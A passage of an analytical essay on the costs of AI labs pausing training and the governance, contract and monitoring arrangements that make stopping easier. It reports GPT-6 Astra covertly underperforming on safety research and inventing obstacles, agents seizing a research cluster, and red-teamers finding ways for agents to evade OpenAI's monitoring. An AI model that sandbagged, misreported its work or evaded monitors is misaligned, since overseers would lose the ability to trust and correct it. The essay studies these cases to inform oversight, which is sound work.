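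These results depend most on the reuse share. When Anthropic announced its deal with Google and Broadcom, it wrote that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips and can match each job to the chips that suit it best. A company that can do this can use many of its training chips to serve customers. Anthropic earned nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so shifting chips this way could raise its revenue for a while if customers wanted more than it could already supply. Amodei has warned that a shortage of capacity could send customers to competitors, according to EconoTimes.

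Safety research can use chips too. It brings in little revenue, but it serves the purpose of a pause meant to make models safer. A safety team that has planned experiments for a few thousand chips can't make good use of a whole pretraining cluster right away. Extra monitoring, such as OpenAI added in August, could use some of the remaining chips.

How much of its computing a lab can reuse during a pause also depends on why it paused. If a particular model behaves badly, the lab can use the chips for other jobs. But if agents have taken over part of the cluster, as happened at OpenAI in July, the lab may not trust those chips with anything until engineers have rebuilt the system. The share it can't reuse could then start near 100% and fall slowly.

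### Late launches and nervous investors

The formula leaves out the sales a lab loses when its next model is late. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than in the previous quarter, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). That puts it at about $17 billion, or nearly $8 billion every six weeks. Assuming a new model would have raised sales by 10%, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic about $0.8 billion, more than the idle chips cost in the main example.

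The loss would be larger if existing customers left. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Herrera and Kahn report that as of June 2026 customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. That is less than a sixth of what Anthropic owes over the 12 months from September. The company told investors that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

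Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is weaker than expected, Amodei said in December 2025, according to EconoTimes. That financial margin would also help during a voluntary pause, though he was talking about weak demand.

Shareholders may react more strongly than customers. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). CBS News put the company's value at more than $2 trillion when the shares briefly reached $114.99, which implies roughly $1.7 trillion at $97. A 1% fall from there would erase $17 billion in market value, about 35 times the cost of the idle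 chips in the main example.

A lower share price hurts shareholders, makes future fundraising more expensive, and reduces the value of employees' shares, but it doesn't take cash from the company. How far the price falls depends on what investors already expected, so a company that warns them early can soften the effect of a later delay.

According to Sharma, Anthropic says in its S-1 that a team tests each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and that the results may lead the company to delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in the filing of roughly 300. Anthropic tells investors in the filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might not have enough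 capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The insurance warning gives even purely financial investors a reason to accept a pause, because they would bear much of an uninsured loss, while a six-week delay would cost them much less. But they can sell their shares before any catastrophe, whereas missed revenue targets show up in quarterly results.

Anthropic also warned that its safety positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Investors therefore learned that both caution and carelessness might cost them money.

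Anthropic may not have told its investors clearly how much it would give up for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices, and that it would slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry did the same. He also read its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it didn't succeed. On that reading, a pause in AI-assisted research would interrupt the plan that investors had just paid for.

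Anthropic's behaviour since then partly answers him. It announced its six-week pretraining delay only 11 days after listing, so public ownership evidently doesn't prevent a lab from stopping for that long. But the delay sacrificed little, because most research continued. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is allowed to weigh the public good against shareholders' interests, but Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly".

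OpenAI is still private and has weaker finances. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and had $13 billion in revenue (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). By August 2026 its losses were widening and Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In November, Brockman said that OpenAI expected to be ready to list in 2027 and that most of its revenue now came from businesses (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

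OpenAI spends far more than it earns and needs new investors, so it has more reason than Anthropic to fear looking slow. Yet it paused training twice in 2026 after filing its S-1. Staying private may have made that easier. Mawson reports that when OpenAI announced the filing, it wrote that there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", though OpenAI did not name safety pauses among them.

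### Employees who own shares

Staff can also make a pause expensive by leaving. The forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, written after OpenAI's staff revolt of November 2023, sets out the argument:

1. A pause falls hardest on the people who train frontier models. They tend to have high status and long service, so they can rally their colleagues against it.
2. If they quit, they take valuable knowledge to labs that haven't paused, which then advance faster.
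3. Executives can foresee this, so they have a strong incentive never to pause.

A commenter added that labs pay employees partly in ownership of future profits, which would be worth much less if the company stopped improving its models. Suppose an Anthropic employee owned shares worth $4 million at the listing. Staff could sell 10% on the first day, according to Dina in the report on that listing, and an employee who did so would have kept $3.6 million in shares. If a pause then lowered the share price by 5%, the employee would lose $180,000, while someone paid entirely in cash would lose nothing. The commenter wanted labs to pay mainly in money, and another suggested that they buy back shares already issued.

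Critics in the same discussion thought the post exaggerated the upheaval. One pointed out that software companies often reorganise and sometimes move people between very different teams. People who run servers or clean data can do much the same work whatever the data is for. The relatively few researchers who would need new projects probably already have ideas for safety work.

Another objection is that a lab can't slow its rivals for long by paying its own researchers to stay. Skilled people are scarce because few have had access to large clusters of chips, but the supply will grow as newcomers learn the work, and AI may eventually replace much of that labour.

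Events in 2026 give the critics some support. Anthropic is moving many of its technical staff to safety work, though it is too early to know how many will leave. More than 1,200 AI company employees, many of whom presumably own shares, have signed the open letter about slowing development. But the letter asks for everyone to slow down, which threatens a company's share value less than pausing alone would.

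Share ownership can also make employees more cautious. Someone who must hold most of their shares for years would lose a lot if an incident ruined the company. The incentive to resist a pause is therefore strongest among employees who think the danger is small or expect to sell before an incident happens.

### AI that does worse on safety work

Even if employees agree to switch to safety research, the AI systems they rely on may do that work badly. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 4, 2026) that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

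OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks framed as either safety or capabilities research. It completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work and grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

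Taken at face value, those numbers mean a lab would need about 1.6 times as much AI labour to complete the same number of items once it called the work safety research. A lab that moved 1,000 agents from capabilities to safety would get the output of about 625. The ratio may not hold for other kinds of task. The loss probably matters most for research that looks harmful out of context, such as teaching a model to evade monitors in order to improve them.

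The ratio understates the burden because the behaviour is hidden. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, so managers could believe they had moved a large share of their effort when much less useful work was getting done. Staff then have to check the results by hand, and they are in short supply during a pause. OpenAI thought open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. It would also have let staff assign the work to another model or do it themselves.

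Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour "could undermine that work", according to Nolan. It also warned that it may become less able to measure how aligned its models are.

### The government as a customer

A lab that limits the use of its models can also lose government business. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and called the government's actions retaliatory, but that a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the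 case.

Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however it ends. Customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

This dispute was about permitted uses, so it doesn't show that the government would punish a lab for a training pause. The appeals court's reasoning is more troubling. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A lab needs that same ability to correct or withdraw a dangerous model. If customers who depend on a model for critical work share the court's view, they may prefer suppliers that give up some control, and those suppliers would find it harder to respond to a warning sign.

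The government has also pushed in the other direction, as with the June directive on Fable 5, so executives can't assume that officials will always object to a stop or always support one.

### Whether rivals may agree to stop

Many of the people who build these models think all labs should respond to competitive pressure by slowing down together. In their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", they ask for an international framework and write that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace development.

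Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement among developers to do this might be illegal in the United States.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", meaning without hearing any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

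The risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's analysis |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work |
| The labs sign a formal agreement to pause | High, because a court might condemn it per se |

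For a pause to work, labs need firm commitments, notices to one another, checks and penalties so that they can trust that their rivals have stopped. All of these are evidence of an agreement, which makes the pause easier to attack in court.

Safety might not hold up as a defence for labs even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. But a lab's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, class actions, suits by state attorneys general, and damages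 of three times the proven loss.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the antitrust uncertainty by stating when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. They have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Congress could go further and require labs to stop at defined capability thresholds. That would remove most of the antitrust problem, because a lab that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. Felstead saw no sign in June that such a law was imminent.

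On November 30, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman suggested that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only with adequate safeguards in place. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring capability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each actual next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. A limit on capability would therefore be a perplexity that a lab could not go below without showing that its safeguards were good enough.

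Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought the limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. That objection is strong because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a lab at the limit could keep building more dangerous agents while complying with it.

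The proposal would also have to address the antitrust problem. Competitors who agree not to exceed a level of capability are limiting the quality of what they sell, and by Felstead's reasoning the agreement might be illegal even with the safeguard condition.

### What a joint pause would and wouldn't save

If the legal problem were solved and every frontier developer stopped the same activity for the same period, some costs of a pause would fall sharply and others would stay the same.

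| Cost | Source of the cost | Effect of a joint pause |
|---|---|---|
| Payments for reserved chips | Contracts | None |
| Loss of customers to a better model | Expectations about rivals | Falls sharply |
| Later revenue from new models | Expectations about demand | Falls somewhat, because customers have less reason to switch while they wait |
| Lower share price | Expectations about future profit | Uncertain |
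| Staff leaving for rivals | Expectations about careers and shares | Falls, because rivals have paused too |
| AI that does worse on safety research | Behaviour of the model | None |

A joint pause would have an uncertain effect on share prices. Investors would no longer worry that one lab was falling behind, but they might conclude that AI will take longer to become profitable, or that it is more dangerous than they had thought. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on optimism about AI. A pause by one lab would mostly move money between AI companies, but a joint pause could lower the value of the whole sector, along with chipmakers and data-centre owners.

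A joint pause could also make idle chips harder to use. A lab that pauses alone might rent its spare chips to a rival that needs them, if its contracts allow it. If every lab pauses the same work, they all have spare chips at once, and only customers and safety researchers are left to use them.

Most of the savings in the table also depend on who joins. If Chinese developers continue, customers and investors will still compare the paused labs with them. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so a customer can download one and keep using it whatever the American labs agree to. A pause among American companies would therefore protect each company only from its American competitors.

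## Governance, contract terms and team structures that make a change easier

A lab can decide in advance who may order it to stop, what evidence should trigger a stop and how much stopping will cost, even though it can't control whether its rivals pause. Each of these arrangements usually shortens only one or two of the four intervals, so a lab with several of them can still be slow to change course.

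### Who may order a stop

Developers can decide faster when everyone knows who may order a stop. Among the leading labs, OpenAI has published the most detailed rules on this, largely because two state attorneys general insisted on them.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these:

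- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as the directors.
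- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority.

In 2023, OpenAI's directors lacked reliable information and tried to solve the problem by dismissing the chief executive. The committee now has a right to information and can block a single model without dismissing anyone.

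Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign against the restructuring, called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. But the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the company's directors meant little at first, because the two boards had the same members apart from Kolter, as a former employee pointed out in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have at least one nonprofit director besides Kolter who doesn't sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

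The Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter later testified that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. That is some evidence against Weissman's view, though weaker than an order would have been.

The memorandum has a bigger gap: it explicitly mentions halting releases but not training runs. The committee also oversees safety practices in model development, so it could argue that its approval right extends to training. But both of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents during training and testing, and the power to halt releases alone would not have prevented those incidents.

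The other labs publish less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) compared the safety frameworks of 12 developers, including the rules on who decides. The table combines its findings with the later changes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Lab | Who makes the decision | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Executives, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The nonprofit's safety committee and the boards |
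| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Not public |

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to choose a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust receives safety reports and must approve some risk assessments, but it has no published right to stop a model itself. If executives refused to stop, the trustees would have to work through the directors, who would have to overrule or replace the executives. That could take weeks, and OpenAI's 2023 crisis suggests that staff and investors might get the decision reversed.

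Google DeepMind has become less open about who has a role in these decisions. Version 2.0 of its framework named three internal councils, but version 3.0, published in September 2025, names none. Staff may know whom to contact, but outsiders can't tell whether anybody there could stop a model over the objections of Google's management.

### Triggers set in advance

Even when it is clear who decides, the decision-maker can hesitate. A trigger shortens decision time by specifying in advance what a given finding requires. The best evidence is OpenAI's quick restriction of internal work on Astra in August 2026. The two-week training pause cannot be credited to the trigger because it began in late July, before OpenAI reached its "Critical" rating, although SiliconANGLE presented the pause as another response to that rating.

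Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on whether the developer commits to halting development when it can't put the necessary safeguards in place. Four developers got 50%, which means a partial commitment with important gaps, and the other eight got 25% or less.

| Developer | Commitment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To halt further development at the Critical level | Does not cover withdrawing a model already in use |
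| Anthropic | To pause training of more capable models, and withdraw released ones as a last resort | Vaguer about released models; Anthropic dropped the pause pledge in February 2026 |
| Meta | To stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | It "may temporarily fully shut down" a system | Leaves the choice to xAI, and only for "material and unjustifiable" risks |

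Meta's condition that a model must uniquely enable a threat could defeat the purpose of a trigger. If two companies with that rule developed the same dangerous capability in the same month, neither model would meet the condition, and neither company would have to stop.

Stelling and colleagues judged only published documents, so a developer may score badly despite having strong private rules, or score well while ignoring its promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at what companies had done in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They split the eight pledges that companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched the public disclosures of 16 companies for evidence of each item.

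The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These low scores may be misleading, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence by the end of 2024, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret. The wider problem is that nobody had arranged to check whether the companies were doing what they had promised.

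None of those pledges required a company to stop anything. OpenAI's computing pledge and Anthropic's pause pledge were more demanding, and neither lasted. In August, OpenAI kept its promise about Critical models, which was more specific than the computing pledge because it specified what OpenAI had to do at a named level of risk. Keeping it delayed the next flagship model by only weeks.

### What authorities can stop

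Laws could make a trigger harder to abandon. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A lab that breaks a promise to halt risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law also gives developers a legal reason to remove firm promises from their frameworks.

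Reporting rules help authorities learn about a danger sooner, but they don't stop it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares several of these rules. California allows 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

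Some governments can block or remove a model. In China, a company must register a public-facing generative model that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before launch. Zhang and colleagues point out that these rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, so a model could pass without anyone testing it for catastrophic risks. In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

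The United States has no general power of this kind. In June 2026, the government used export controls against Claude Fable 5. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration also asked OpenAI that month to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval for each customer, because of security concerns. A request can work quickly because it needs no legal procedure, but a company can refuse it, and less cautious companies are more likely to.

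These powers mostly apply to models the public can use. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and California's law mainly requires a lab to do what it has promised. The decision to stop a training run still rests almost entirely with the lab.

### Contracts that leave room to stop

Executives will decide more quickly if stopping doesn't breach contracts or waste billions of dollars. Some useful contract terms already exist, but others are only ideas.

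| Term | Status |
|---|---|
| Cancelling computing capacity on notice | Exists in Anthropic's SpaceX contract, with 90 days' notice |
| Deferring or reselling computing capacity during a safety pause | Proposed; no public example at OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions | Exists at OpenAI |
| Warning investors that safety tests may delay a release | Exists in Anthropic's S-1 |
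| Withdrawing a model immediately for safety reasons, with an older one as a substitute | Proposed as a standard term for large customers |

A right to defer would let a lab hand back chips for a few weeks and use them later. The supplier would charge for it, and the most a lab should pay, as a share of its bill for those chips, is roughly:

chance of a pause in a given year × weeks/52 × share of chips that cannot be reused

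If there is a 50% chance of a six-week pause each year and the lab can find other work for four-fifths of the chips, the right is worth 0.5 × 6/52 × 0.2, or about 1.2% of the annual bill. If the lab can't reuse any of the chips, the right is worth about 5.8%. Suppliers may want more than that, because one incident could lead several labs to pause at once and leave the supplier with chips that nobody else needs. A right to resell would also be worth less in that case, because the lab would struggle to find a buyer.

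OpenAI bars its directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they decide a safety question. Shareholders invested under that rule, so they have little ground to complain about a halt. The rule can fail if executives describe a safety question as a commercial one, and a late release usually raises both kinds of question.

Customers need notice before a model is retired for ordinary reasons, because they have to test a replacement. OpenAI gave two weeks for GPT-4o, and Anthropic's published policy in 2025 was to give developers at least 60 days. Either would be much too long for a dangerous model. A separate contract clause could allow faster withdrawal for safety reasons, but customers might suspect a lab of using it to drop a model that was merely expensive to run. Requiring the lab to publish its evidence within a month or so would make this harder.

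### Incident owners, off switches and drills

In the 1980s, researchers began studying what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts reported in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) that even the most junior sailor on a carrier's deck had a duty to suspend flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first. Nobody punished a sailor for a mistaken call. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld added in 1999 that staff in such organisations treat small failures as possible signs of larger ones, and that in an emergency authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem.

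OpenAI did the opposite in June 2026, when on-call staff traced suspicious activity to a test and then advised that the test did not need to stop. A rule like the carrier's would have required those who wanted to continue the test to justify continuing.

Research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, focused on those with good records, so it may have credited their success to habits that less successful organisations shared. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) found a series of near-accidents in the US nuclear weapons command, which had many of the same features. A carrier's crew also repeats the same operations thousands of times and knows what an accident looks like, whereas an AI lab's staff may not recognise a new kind of misbehaviour in a model.

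Letting junior staff stop a run will cause false alarms, but these can be worth accepting. Suppose a stop costs $60,000 in lost work and an undetected escape would do $30 million of damage. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real escape is above 1 in 500. The greater danger is that people stop taking alarms seriously after many false ones.

**An owner for incidents.** One person who receives every report can connect warnings that look harmless separately, and so recognize a problem sooner. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 outage didn't know about the message board that responders had seen eight days earlier. The company introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues in September, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Of the 12 developers that Stelling and colleagues examined, only Anthropic documented in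 detail a senior post with overall responsibility for risk, and it was unclear from its policy whether the holder makes decisions or checks other people's. An owner can also become a bottleneck, so the post needs a deputy who can act at night.

In November, OpenAI presented *Control Room*, a central system that tracks every job running a model across its research computers and can stop any of them. This shortens the time between deciding to stop a model and stopping it. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) connects the system with an incident in September, when an alert failed to trigger the expected stop. If Control Room breaks down, model output stops. A complete list of jobs should also help prevent delays like the one in July, when OpenAI needed ten days to find and shut down the last copy of one model.

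Under this design, a fault in Control Room could halt research across the company, and frustrated engineers may look for ways around it. Control Room is also an obvious target for a misbehaving agent, and agents took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters in July.

Under OpenAI's monitoring rule, a run stops by default if staff can't clear an alert within 30 minutes, which shortens decision time. The rule works only where OpenAI has monitoring in place, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors.

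People will pause part of a system sooner than all of it, so it helps to build systems whose parts can be paused separately. After withdrawing a long-running model from internal use, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause one session without affecting others. The user then decides whether to continue, but users usually want the job finished, so a colleague with no stake in the task would be a better judge.

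**Rehearsals.** The September shutdown failed when staff needed it, and a drill might have found the fault first. NVIDIA's framework promises "regular safety drills", which Stelling and colleagues singled out for praise. But occasional drills can't prove that a switch is reliable. A lab would need about 300 successful tests in a row to be 95% confident that a switch fails less than once in 100 uses, because a switch with that failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 299 straight tests (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05). Running that many tests would take 75 years with quarterly drills but only ten months with one automated test a day. Staff still need the quarterly drills, because an automated test can't check whether the person on call knows what to do.

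**Written restart criteria** keep a lab from resuming too early, as OpenAI did on July 7, and make a justified restart quicker to approve, though they don't make a stop faster. They are most credible if staff write them before managers start weighing the losses from the pause. OpenAI's early guidelines for documenting the safety of a training run, published in September, cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misbehaviour. Besides listing repairs, the criteria should require people who didn't design a repair to try to defeat it, because agents can find another route.

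### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider may recognise a danger that staff have grown used to, and can check a lab's account of its own progress. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their job is to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

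Evaluators invited by a lab have less power than bank supervisors, who have legal powers. The evaluators can only report, and the lab can end the invitation. METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn had this weakness, since the company could redact most of the key evidence and drop a planned check.

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) had more practical results. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents as of July 21. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and reported that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored at all when their tests began. OpenAI had said in August that it was already monitoring many of its training runs. The two accounts may refer to different dates, but the discrepancy shows why an outside check is useful. OpenAI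 now monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

The July attack on Hugging Face had already given OpenAI its own reasons to improve monitoring, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the evaluators. Their access would be more dependable if a contract fixed how long it lasts, listed what the lab may redact, and let them publicly report that the lab refused a request. None of the 12 developers in Stelling and colleagues' study promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

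### Staff who raise concerns

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

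The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the investigation's findings. Both accounts may be partly true, since someone can break a rule on confidential information while doing real safety work, and OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect. Whoever is right, if other employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, they will ask permission first or say nothing, which lengthens recognition time. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a list of what staff may tell evaluators without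 approval.

Developers' written protections for whistleblowers vary widely. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy promised an anonymous channel for reporting breaches, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also ruled out agreements that could stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns. Stelling and colleagues scored it 90% for whistleblower protections. They gave OpenAI 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy but did not promise protection from retaliation.

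California's Senate Bill 53 bars a developer from retaliating against employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to a nonprofit evaluator such as METR. As labs come to rely on embedded evaluators, legislators could extend it to reports made to approved evaluators.

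### Easy to stop, easy to loosen

A lab that can change its rules quickly in response to danger can also weaken them quickly in response to a rival's launch. Making the rules harder to change helps protect safeguards, but it also delays a decision to stop.

Safety frameworks are already easy to loosen. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 defined one danger level partly as AI doubling the pace of research compared with 2020 to 2024, while version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating" it. Stelling and colleagues found no clear public justification for these changes. The companies may have sincerely changed their minds, and DeepMind's private rules may be stricter, but outsiders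 can now check less against the published rules.

The remedy is to make it easier to add a safety restriction than to remove one. One engineer could have the authority to halt a run, while restarting it would take two people, including one from outside the team that wants the results. A lab could be allowed to tighten a safety rule overnight but required to publish any relaxation, with reasons, 30 days before it takes effect. OpenAI's agreement with California partly follows this pattern, because the committee can block a release that the thresholds allow, and the attorney general must get notice before anyone weakens the committee. But the notice requirement doesn't cover changes to the thresholds.

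If rules can only be loosened after a delay, a lab may have to keep a useless safeguard for another month when a rule turns out to be mistaken. Slow restarts can also discourage people from stopping at all. An engineer who expects every halt to last two weeks will want to be very sure before ordering one. An aircraft carrier can resume flying soon after a false alarm, which is partly why a junior sailor can risk raising one. A lab could likewise let its incident owner and one independent colleague clear a false alarm within the hour, and keep the full restart criteria for cases where they find a real fault or can't explain what happened.
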